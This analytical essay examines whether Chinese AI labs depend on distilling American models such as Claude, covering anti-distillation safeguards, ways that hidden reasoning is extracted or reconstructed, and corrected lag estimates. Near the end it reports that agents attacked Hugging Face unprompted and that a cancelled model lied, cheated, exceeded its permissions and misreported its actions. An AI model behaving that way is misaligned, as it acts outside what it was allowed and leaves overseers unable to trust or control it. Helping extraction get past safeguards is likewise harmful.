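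Anthropic introduced its countermeasures in stages. When it released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, it stopped new accounts from changing the instructions and messages that precede Claude's reasoning, a common way to make the model reveal it. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that on 24 September Anthropic began charging for some blocked requests, so that failed attempts would cost money. The Tribune adds that Anthropic restricted the movement of reasoning between accounts, limited how much persistent abusers could use Claude, and deployed a two-stage classifier to recognise and block extraction. Anthropic also restricts the transfer of sessions or reasoning from its more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

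On 12 October Anthropic announced that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI has taken similar measures. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI's own testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1% of attempts, down from 54%.

Anthropic probably cut off a lot of traffic, since the measures may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. But the 90–99% figure comes from Anthropic's internal evaluation. Anthropic can only count extraction that it detects, so if some distillers have become better at hiding, the true drop is smaller.

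A 99% cut can also leave a useful amount of data. One per cent of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba is about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune its small models. A developer trying to improve a frontier model would need more and better examples than that, but could concentrate on the tasks where its own model usually fails.

The figure also covers only reasoning, and customers can still see most of Claude's actions when it works as a coding agent. ChinaTalk points out that a follower can train on these actions, check the code by running it, and then do its own reinforcement learning. It also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways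 around the safeguards.

### Reports of a longer lag in November

By late November, journalists were reporting that the safeguards against distillation had slowed Chinese developers down. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, gives the most detailed account but relies on anonymous sources. Z.ai had not released its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November as planned, and one source said that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason. Another said that safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had started distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become so difficult to use.

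This is the most direct evidence so far that restrictions affect a follower's schedule, but the delay is fairly small. Z.ai had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year, which would have been a month or so late. The source blamed the possible further delay, into the first quarter of 2027 or later, on new American restrictions on computing power. Moonshot's change of teachers also suggests that a developer can lose Claude and still have a good source of outputs.

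The most alarming figure, nine months, comes from Tom's Hardware and isn't a measurement. Tom's Hardware starts from an estimate of three to six months and says the gap could reach nine if distillation becomes harder still, without naming anyone who calculated this. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so safeguards announced in October can't have caused that lag.

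The timing of a change in US chip policy makes the effect of the safeguards harder to measure. On 19 November a US rule began to require licences for large amounts of computing power that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The Business Times puts the threshold at roughly the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, so the main effect may come later. But Moonshot had reportedly already scrapped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

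If a developer loses access to chips and a teacher model within weeks, either loss may delay its next release. The effects of chips and distillation were also combined before the restrictions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire notes that the White House attributed Kimi K3's capability to both distillation and banned American chips in Thailand.

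The benchmark changed too, when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October. In late November Tom's Hardware reported index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 18 points, compared with 3 before the rebuild. The new test alone added 9 of the 15 extra points. Much of the rest probably came from Fable 5.2, which is new and stronger than the previous leader.

When a leader speeds up, the gap in points starts to widen at once, but the lag in months grows only later. Suppose an independent follower is six months behind and both companies gain 14 points a year. If the leader speeds up to 21 points a year, the gap grows from 7 points to 10.5 over the next six months. By then, the follower has only just reached the level the leader had when it sped up, so the backward-looking lag is still six months. After another six months, the lag is eight months. A sudden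 jump in the measured lag is therefore unlikely to come from a leader that has only just accelerated.

### Why six weeks is too short

About six weeks passed between Anthropic's announcement and the late-November reports. A large training run alone takes perhaps three months, so if a follower had started one on the day of the announcement, it would not have finished before mid-January. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and testing would have added more time. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so at that pace its next major release wasn't due until around January 2027 anyway.

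Followers also keep the outputs they collected before October. A developer could use its saved transcripts to train several more models, though they'd become less useful as the leaders moved further ahead. The safeguards might therefore have a small effect at first and a larger one in late 2027.

An early comparison could be misleading. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in early November, after the safeguards, and Raschka's tracker gave it a lag of 64 days, compared with 95 for K3. Moonshot had probably done most of the training or collected most of the data before October, and the difference in lag probably reflects chance in the timing of releases rather than any benefit from losing access to Claude's reasoning.

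An effect could appear sooner in the last stages of training, when a developer may fine-tune the student model on a teacher model's answers or use the teacher to grade the student's answers. If Z.ai was still doing this for GLM-5.5 in October, better safeguards could have delayed the model by a few weeks. That would fit the Reuters account, but so would an ordinary delay in training a very large model. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.ai used as the base for GLM-5.4.

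The lag also normally varies a lot. If it grew by two or three months in early 2027, it would still be within Epoch AI's past range of four to fourteen months, so one late model would not show that the safeguards had worked.

### ByteDance's decision to stop distilling

In July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff at Seed, the company's AI division, that they could no longer distill any other company's models. Zhang acknowledged that giving up distillation was making ByteDance fall behind, according to Hindustan Times. He accepted this partly because he doubted that ByteDance could overtake the leaders by copying them. AI Under Heaven, citing The Information, reports that he also wanted to avoid angering the White House.

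His statement is consistent with copying having saved the company time. A founder also has little reason to tell his staff that their models are falling behind competitors' unless he believes it. But the public knows his remarks only at second hand, and he could have had several reasons for making them, including that it is more comfortable to blame a weak position on a principled decision than on poor research. No published scores show how far ByteDance fell behind, or whether it started to do so after July.

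ByteDance's earlier policy complicates the test further. According to AI Under Heaven, ByteDance used to distill OpenAI's products but has banned the distillation of all closed-weight models since 2023. If its researchers obeyed that ban, the July decision removed only open-weight teachers, which are usually months behind the frontier, and the harm to its progress from giving up the best closed models would have built up over three years. If they ignored the ban, the July decision could have been a much bigger change. An analyst comparing ByteDance's progress before and after July would first need to know whether its researchers had obeyed the earlier ban.

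ByteDance is also unusual because it has other sources of revenue and can afford to sell weaker models while it develops its own methods. A start-up with fewer chips and no other business would probably lose more from the same decision. AI Under Heaven cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that some Chinese developers distilled Claude because they lacked chips and good data, and did it "just to be fast".

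### Other reasons for releases to move together

A follower can release a model similar to a leader's a few months later without having copied any outputs. Companies choose release dates partly for publicity. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and a photograph accompanying Shen's article shows the company promoting it the next day at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. If Moonshot chose the date to suit the conference, the measured lag depends partly on the conference calendar. Safety work also affects release dates. The Straits Times reported that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra testing.

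Developers also draw on the same inputs. A new generation of chips or a published training method can help companies in both countries at about the same time. Some specialist vendors sell practice tasks for reinforcement learning. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists these tasks among the things Chinese developers get from the United States, along with smuggled chips, information from espionage and help from American models. A follower that buys the same tasks a few months after the leader may improve in the same order and at the same pace without querying the leader's model.

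A release can also change what a follower tries to build. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. If the source is right, DeepSeek's entire language-model programme is a response to ChatGPT's release. Blocking access to ChatGPT's answers would not have prevented that response, because the release itself showed that chatbots were worth building.

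### A decisive test

The best test would vary when followers get access to a capability, for reasons unrelated to their progress. For example, the leading American developers could agree to withhold either the hacking skills or the mathematical skills of new models for three months longer than the other. They would randomly choose which skill to withhold longer first and switch between them in later releases, so that the result didn't depend on how difficult each skill was or how much it interested followers.

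Suppose that before the experiment, followers reached each new level of both skills six months after the leaders had it internally. During the experiment, they take 6.5 months in mathematics and nine months in hacking. The extra half-month in mathematics is the effect of chip rules and anything else that slows both skills equally. The hacking lag grew by 2.5 months more than the mathematics lag, and that difference is the effect of waiting for the leaders to release the hacking skills. Since the leaders withheld those skills for three extra months, β would be 2.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.83. If followers were independent, the two lags would have grown by the same amount and β would be zero.

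All the leading developers would have to take part, because otherwise a follower could use another company's model, as Z.ai did. They would also have to prevent skills from leaking through unrelated answers. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous hacking or biological capabilities even when the collected exchanges barely cover those subjects. If followers learned hacking from the leaders' mathematical reasoning, the experiment would make them look more independent than they are.

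An analyst would need these data for each capability level:

- the dates on which the leader and each follower first reached it internally
- the date from which each follower could collect outputs at that level, including through resellers
- scores on private tests that stay the same throughout the experiment
- how many chips each follower had and when it started training
- which outputs each follower used, and at what stage of training

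A single delayed release would not be enough to distinguish full dependence (a β of 1) from a β of 0.5. If followers' finishing dates vary by about two months for unrelated reasons, an analyst would need about 14 dates for the withheld skill and 14 for the other one. Five followers with two major releases each per year could provide these in about a year and a half. In practice it would take longer, because a new chip rule would affect several followers at once, so their dates would not be fully independent.

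Without such an experiment, a weaker test will become possible in 2027. ByteDance had renounced distillation before the October safeguards, so they should have had little effect on it if its researchers kept to that decision. Moonshot and Z.ai were still distilling. If losing access to Claude's reasoning matters, the models these two companies started training after October should compare less well with ByteDance's than their earlier models did. Moonshot also depends heavily on rented overseas chips, so the comparison would need records of how much computing power each company lost. An analyst would also need to know when each company started training its models and what data it used, and none of the three has an obvious reason to publish this.

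## Estimating the months saved and correcting a published lag

Until someone runs such a test, correcting a published lag requires rough estimates of the time that copying saves. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has said that the question lacks quantitative analysis. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, call distillation a threat to American security but admit that the amount of capability it transfers is "unclear and disputed". They also worry that distillation makes Chinese developers look more independent than they are, and compare this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had built more missiles than the United States.

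Some writers list the necessary corrections without quantifying them. The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, accepts that Z.ai's model was four to seven months behind, but only if one counts from public release, leaves out the Mythos models, and ignores that Z.ai distilled it from Claude. The lag equation accounts for the time before release, but the effect of distillation is much harder to express in months.

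### How many months copying might save

The most direct estimate comes from Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington. In an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, researchers put Chinese AI three to six months behind the best American models, and Khan says the gap could almost double without distillation. Distillation would therefore save a little under three to six months. The article includes no calculation, and by saying "could", Khan seems to be giving a possible value more than a best guess.

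The article explains why the saving might be large. American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024. A follower that trains on the finished model's answers gets some of the benefit without repeating all the trial and error. This matters most to companies with few chips, and each of the American tech giants has a larger number of advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined.

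Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the growth of reinforcement learning. He thinks a stronger teacher now helps less, because a student has to learn from its own attempts. He doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor in what Chinese developers achieve in post-training (the stages after a model has learned to predict text), and he doubts that the effect of distillation will be easy to measure as a time gap. He does expect distillation to bring large gains where a developer has not yet built its own training methods. In February 2026 he thought Claude was an especially valuable teacher of agentic work, though he expected other models to catch up within months.

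Khan and Lambert could both be right about different skills. A follower that has never trained a model to operate a computer might save half a year by copying a model that can. It might save almost nothing in mathematics, where it already has good problems and a program to mark the answers. The average saving would then depend heavily on which skills the benchmark tests.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI approaches the question through computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Copying can make up for this only if it helps poorer companies more than richer ones. Epoch doubts that copying ideas helps them more, because rich companies also read poor companies' papers and hire their researchers. Copying ideas can still be quick. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the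 shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

Distillation favours the follower more clearly, since the leader has no better model to learn from. Epoch found that for the Qwen models DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, distillation replaced several times as much pre-training compute on GPQA, a science test, and orders of magnitude more on the mathematics test MATH. These are narrow tests, so Epoch also considered Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most that sixfold saving. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs several times over, but probably not tenfold.

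Epoch doesn't convert this into months, but a simple model can. Suppose distillation divides the computing power a follower needs by k, and the follower's effective computing power (its chips combined with the efficiency of its methods) grows by a factor of g each year. Without distillation, the follower would have to wait until its computing power had grown k-fold, so

months saved = 12 × ln k ÷ ln g

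If g is 10, a threefold reduction saves 5.7 months and a twofold reduction saves 3.6. If g is 5, the threefold reduction saves 8.2 months. These results are close to Khan's, but they support his estimate only weakly because both growth rates are invented. The model also assumes that only computing power limits the follower, and a developer short of good engineers or training tasks would save a different amount.

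*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, infers the benefit from the companies' behaviour, arguing that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if all this collecting didn't help them. It adds that China has relatively few businesses selling expert-written data and practice tasks for reinforcement learning, so Chinese developers may depend on American models for them. CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

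This is good evidence that the companies expect to gain more than they spend, but they may not spend much. At the discounts some resellers offer, a company might think it worth collecting millions of answers to save two weeks.

CNAS also explains that no outsider has compared the same Chinese model with and without the American outputs because doing so would require the developer's base model, its private data and the collected outputs. CNAS puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars now, rising to more than a billion by 2027 on Epoch's projections. Test scores don't show how much the outputs helped either. Chinese models are closer to American ones on the programming test SWE-Bench Verified than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, but this may be because programming is easier to distill or because Chinese developers spent more of their limited resources on it.

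A narrower, much cheaper experiment would start from one open base model and repeat only the later training, which cost DeepSeek about $294,000 for R1. Anthropic may already have suitable results from its own distillation research. Its claim of significant uplift from "fewer" exchanges than the Chinese companies took is vague, because those campaigns ranged from 400,000 to 151 million exchanges. If Anthropic published a student model's ECI scores with and without training on Claude's answers, after the same reinforcement learning, anyone could convert the difference into months. At 14 points a year, a gain of 3.5 points equals three months.

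### From exchanges to tokens

When the gain hasn't been measured, commentators often use the amount of text collected as a substitute. For the exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought this was enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. His arithmetic is right apart from rounding, since 16.4 million exchanges of that length contain 164 to 410 billion tokens.

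Anthropic's September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times as many. The table applies Lambert's assumption to them.

| Company | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot | 23 million | 230 billion | 575 billion |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 121 billion | 303 billion |
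| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| Xiaomi | 0.4 million | 4 billion | 10 billion |
| Total | 189.9 million | 1.9 trillion | 4.7 trillion |

The total is between an eighth and a third of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3-Base. Lambert considered 200 billion tokens a reasonable size for a fine-tuning set, and Alibaba alone would have collected about 8 to 19 times that. Alibaba may have thrown most of it away, or the assumed length of an exchange may be too high.

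Other assumptions give smaller totals. Epoch AI suggested that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 per exchange. The September total is 1.5 trillion tokens at that length, and 1.0 trillion at 5,355 tokens per exchange, the average length of DeepSeek's own fine-tuning examples.

Repetition could reduce the useful amount much further. When a model works as an agent, the customer's program usually resends the whole conversation with every request. Suppose a task takes 50 requests, and each adds 500 tokens of new text. The conversation grows to 25,000 tokens by the last request, so the average exchange contains 12,750 tokens. That is well within Lambert's range, but only 500 of those tokens are new. If every exchange in the September counts came from tasks like this, the companies would have processed 2.4 trillion tokens but collected only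 95 billion tokens of distinct text.

Much of the text may also be unsuitable as training examples. Over ten days in June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges passing through the software that Z.ai used to clean extracted reasoning. At the lengths Lambert uses for an exchange, those would contain 8 to 19 billion tokens, compared with 34 to 85 billion for all of Z.ai's traffic in the table.

CNAS overstates what the February figures imply. It says each of the three companies' shares would be orders of magnitude larger than R1's entire fine-tuning set, which Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens. But a third of Lambert's total is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the size of that set. The shares were also very unequal, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 set.

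### Correcting the figure for GLM-5.3

The estimate Barry published for Epoch AI is useful to correct because it concerns a single recent model. Tom's Hardware presented his figure of six to seven months as the lag of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 behind Claude Opus 5.5, but Barry compared GLM-5.3 with older models that had the same score. His estimate also covers only hacking, since he used Epoch's Cyber ECI, a version of the index built from cybersecurity tests.

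The correction needs four inputs, and the ranges for three of them are partly guesswork.

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured lag | 6.5 months | 6.5 months | The middle of Barry's range |
| Leader's holding period | 1 month | 3 months | A short hold, or one about as long as Anthropic's with Mythos |
| Follower's holding period | 0 months | 1 month | Z.ai's announcement and release dates |
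| Months saved by copying | 0 months | 6.5 months | No saving, or a saving as long as the measured lag |

The estimate should use the leader's holding period for the closed model that GLM-5.3 matched, but outsiders don't know how long that was. The table instead uses Mythos Preview, the best-documented substitute. Its holding period was fifteen weeks, counted to Fable 5's public release, which the table rounds down to three months. That is probably too long for the matched model, which raised fewer security concerns than Mythos Preview.

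Z.ai's dates roughly indicate how long the follower held its finished model. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and its scores on 14 August 2026 and planned to release it about two weeks later, after security assessments. The holding period was therefore at least about two weeks if Barry counted to the release, but could have been almost zero if he counted to the announcement.

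The upper value for copying extends Khan's estimate to this model by letting the lag double. The lower value assumes that Z.ai would have reached the same capability just as soon without copying. That would fit Z.ai's account, which says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gained its hacking skills from more post-training and from reinforcement learning on longer and more varied tasks. But a saving of exactly zero is unlikely, because Anthropic says Z.ai collected another American model's solutions.

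The development lag comes first:

shortest: 6.5 + 1 − 1 = 6.5 months

longest: 6.5 + 3 − 0 = 9.5 months

Adding the months saved by copying gives the independent lag:

shortest: 6.5 + 0 = 6.5 months

longest: 9.5 + 6.5 = 16 months

The range of 6.5 to 16 months illustrates the method and is not a confidence interval. Its two ends are unlikely because each requires every input to be at its extreme at once. The true figure could also exceed 16 months, because the evidence doesn't limit the saving to 6.5 months and Khan's estimate covers only distillation. A follower may also save time by using a leader's model to write code or plan experiments.

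The development lag is 8 months and the independent lag is 11.25 months when every input is in the middle of its range. In the next table, one input changes at a time while the others stay in the middle. The measured lag also varies over Barry's full range.

| Input that changes | Independent lag at its low value | Independent lag at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Months saved by copying (0 to 6.5) | 8 months | 14.5 months |
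| Leader's holding period (1 to 3) | 10.25 months | 12.25 months |
| Measured lag (6 to 7) | 10.75 months | 11.75 months |
| Follower's holding period (0 to 1) | 11.75 months | 10.75 months |

The saving from copying is by far the largest source of uncertainty in the independent lag. Exact internal dates from every developer would remove about three months of uncertainty, but 6.5 months would remain.

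The choice of test can matter more than either holding period. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind. If the saving can again be anything from zero to the full measured lag, the independent lag is 4 to 11 months, and its middle value falls from 11.25 months to 7.5. A lower measured lag reduces the estimate both directly and by lowering the upper limit on the saving.

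Estimates for the previous model, GLM-5.2, also depend on the test. AISI found it four to seven months behind on hacking, and CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. Before GLM-5.2 came out, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared public and private tests. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, he found Chinese models four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

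In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert explains why developers might tune their models to public tests. Scores on well-known benchmarks directly affect some of these companies' share prices, and many developers buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. An analyst who starts from a public-test lag may therefore need to correct the score before correcting any dates.

Even an accurate development lag doesn't measure how far GLM-5.3 is behind the best model inside an American company. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. If Barry's lag runs to GLM-5.3's release in August, the models GLM-5.3 matched were at the public frontier around February, when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. The development lag therefore leaves out Mythos Preview's lead over the trend.

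### Using the correction without adding errors

An analyst can easily count the holding period twice, particularly for a model released in stages. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that trusted defenders used early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, so an analyst could reasonably start the measured lag at that limited launch instead of at Fable 5's release. Suppose that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, as it nearly did in Anthropic's ExploitBench tests, and that it came out on 28 August.

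| Start of the measured lag | Measured lag | Leader's holding period | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited launch, 7 April | 143 days | 42 days | 185 days |
| Fable 5, 9 June | 80 days | 105 days | 185 days |

Both rows are correct and give the same answer, before subtracting any time that Z.ai held its own model. The mistake is to add the 143 days from the first row to the 105 days from the second, which gives 248 days and counts the nine weeks between April and June twice.

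Doubling the wrong lag causes a similar problem. Khan's three to six months is a typical figure based on release dates. Adding the holding period and then doubling the result would turn the longest development lag for GLM-5.3 into 19 months. Three of those months would come from doubling the time Anthropic held its model, and that time has nothing to do with how much Z.ai saved by copying.

Exchange counts can't replace the estimate of months saved. DeepSeek trained Qwen models of several sizes on the same 800,000 examples from R1, and their scores on the AIME mathematics competition, as listed by Epoch AI, differed by up to 44 points. The model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, the 7-billion model 55.5%, and the 32-billion model 72.6%. If two followers collected equal amounts of text from Claude, the one with the better base model could learn much more from it, or could already have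 most of the abilities that text would teach.

A corrected figure for one model also shouldn't be applied to all followers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each lag on the day a model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind. Holding periods also differ. Artificial Analysis had already scored K3.1 Pro by 28 October, according to IT之家, a week before Moonshot published the weights.

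Which follower is ahead depends on the skill being measured. GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch's hacking index, but on Artificial Analysis's general index in October it scored 32, while K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. A model's standing can also vary between hacking skills. CNA reports Z.ai's own results, which show GLM-5.3 level with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but behind it at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%).

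The months saved probably vary at least as much between followers as the measured lags do. ByteDance has given up distillation, so its direct saving should now be close to zero, while Alibaba's could be large. But an analyst can't assume zero saving for models ByteDance trained before July, because it reportedly let its researchers learn from open-weight models until then. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has acquired an American model's skills, others can distill them from the Chinese model. ByteDance may therefore have gained some of Claude's abilities through Qwen or Kimi without querying Claude.

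## What happens if the leader slows down or stops releasing

The months that copying saves a follower also affect the leader's options. A leader that wants more time for safety work, or a larger lead, could slow its research, keep its new models private, or continue selling them while blocking copying. In each case, a follower whose progress is tied to the leader's would respond differently from an independent one.

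In round numbers based on ChinaTalk's estimates, China's measured lag is seven months, and American companies hold their models about two months longer before release than Chinese companies do. The development lag is therefore nine months. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation saves Chinese developers about 6.5 months. By that estimate, they would be roughly fifteen months behind without it.

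IFP's estimate starts from computing power. The top American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a 13-month lead. IFP then used experiments such as DeepSeek's with R1 to judge that distillation recovers half of that lead. ChinaTalk calls this evidence useful but scarce, so the fifteen months are only an illustration.

### Slowing the research

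The Economist's article in Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat. The skier can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and slows down when the boat does. If the comparison is right, the United States could accept slower progress for safety without losing its lead.

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". According to 80,000 Hours, his former AI adviser David Sacks said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Sacks assumes that China would keep its speed if the United States slowed down, which is true only of a follower that does not depend on the leader.

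The table shows a case in which the leader halves its speed. It measures progress in months of work at the leader's old speed, starting from the level the leader had reached when it slowed.

| Months since the leader slowed | Leader | Tied follower | Independent follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 27 | 13.5 | 9 | 18 |

The independent follower catches up with the leader after 18 months and then pulls ahead. The tied follower still reaches each level nine months after the leader, although the capability gap between them has halved.

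For the first nine months, both followers make the same progress, because the tied one is still copying what the leader built before it slowed. The leader therefore can't tell from their progress which kind of follower it faces until it has lost half its lead, or all of it if it stops completely.

In an interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down as "absolutely correct". He nevertheless argues in the later *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models. One reason is that AI increasingly helps to build its own successors, which he says has made progress drastically faster since the summer. The other is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face without being told to.

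Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators working inside each company to check, but he does not propose a halt. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit their pace, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries. He argues that without such an agreement, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead.

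A country can slow down for longer if it slows down less, because its lead limits how much progress it can give up. In the example, the leader could stop for nine months, work at half speed for 18, or work at four fifths of its speed for 45 before the independent follower caught up. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of concrete safety demands on the race at perhaps 1–2%. If those demands slowed research by 2%, a nine-month lead would last more than 37 years.

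Amodei's own goal is more ambitious. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. Even a one-year delay would be longer than the nine-month lead. By his own rule, companies in democracies could not safely delay that long unless there were an agreement with China or Chinese developers slowed down too.

Real followers do some research of their own, so the water-skier comparison probably fails when the leader slows below a certain speed. Suppose a follower that has copied the leader's latest model could continue from there at 40% of the leader's old speed. The leader would stay ahead if it halved its speed, but would eventually lose its lead if it slowed to 30%. If it stopped altogether but left its last model on sale, the follower would copy that model by month nine and start to pass it soon afterwards. The follower wouldn't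 need fifteen months, because copying would already have given it the starting point. Epoch AI similarly warns that catching up makes it easier to leapfrog the frontier later.

Some writers think months are the wrong measure of a lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's, and that this will increasingly speed up research as AI improves. Each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last one. If a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds 3.25 months, so American developers could give up half their computing power and lose only about a quarter of that lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates a longer lead, of one to two years for a tenfold advantage. But these estimates are based on past training and may not apply once AI does much of the research.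 Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips and the United States couldn't.

People in Washington told Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, that the United States should tighten export controls and block distillation so that it could slow down more comfortably. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down, since any lead could be larger.

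Qian thinks Americans worry about the lead partly because they count Chinese strengths that would matter little during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. Well-known researchers have returned to China, yet of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025. This is a good reason not to expect a sudden Chinese surge, but it doesn't show how fast China would advance if American developers slowed down.

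A government could give "far enough" a definite meaning by deciding how much progress it was willing to lose and comparing that with a cautious estimate of the lead. For example, the corrected lag for GLM-5.3 was 6.5 to 16 months. Working at half speed for a year would lose six months of progress, slightly less than the low end of that range. That estimate covers only one model's hacking skills, so a real decision would need similar figures for other capabilities.

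### Keeping the models private

A leader can also continue its research at full speed but stop releasing the results. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American companies held each model back for six months longer. In the table, the leader usually holds a model for two months before releasing it, and the tied follower then needs seven months to copy it. The tied follower would need fifteen months on its own, while the independent follower needs nine.

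| Leader's holding period | Tied follower: measured lag | Tied follower: development lag | Independent follower: measured lag | Independent follower: development lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7 months | 9 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| 8 months | 7 months | 15 months | 1 month | 9 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 15 months | Follower releases 3 months earlier | 9 months |

If the leader holds a model back for six more months before release, the tied follower reaches the crossover, where its own research is as quick as waiting and copying. The public still sees a lag of seven months, but the real lag has grown from nine months to fifteen.

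The fifteen months could grow. Epoch AI expects leading companies to use their best models to speed up their own research, and in April 2026 it judged the gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". If a private model makes the leader's research 25% faster, the leader makes fifteen months' worth of progress in a year, while a follower working alone at the old speed makes twelve. Even an independent follower falls three months' worth of progress further behind, and no comparison of released models will show this until the leader releases the results.

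A slowdown in public releases doesn't prove that research has slowed. mtslive's *America First* suggests that American companies could coordinate to slow the release of new capabilities and still preserve their lead, though its author calls this speculation. According to Interconnects, leading developers already keep some models private and use them only to generate training data, so a model can improve a company's products without being released.

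#### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example of a finished model that OpenAI never released. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but cancelled the release at the end of September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short of the company's standard for staying within its permissions. The model also reported its own actions less honestly, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026).

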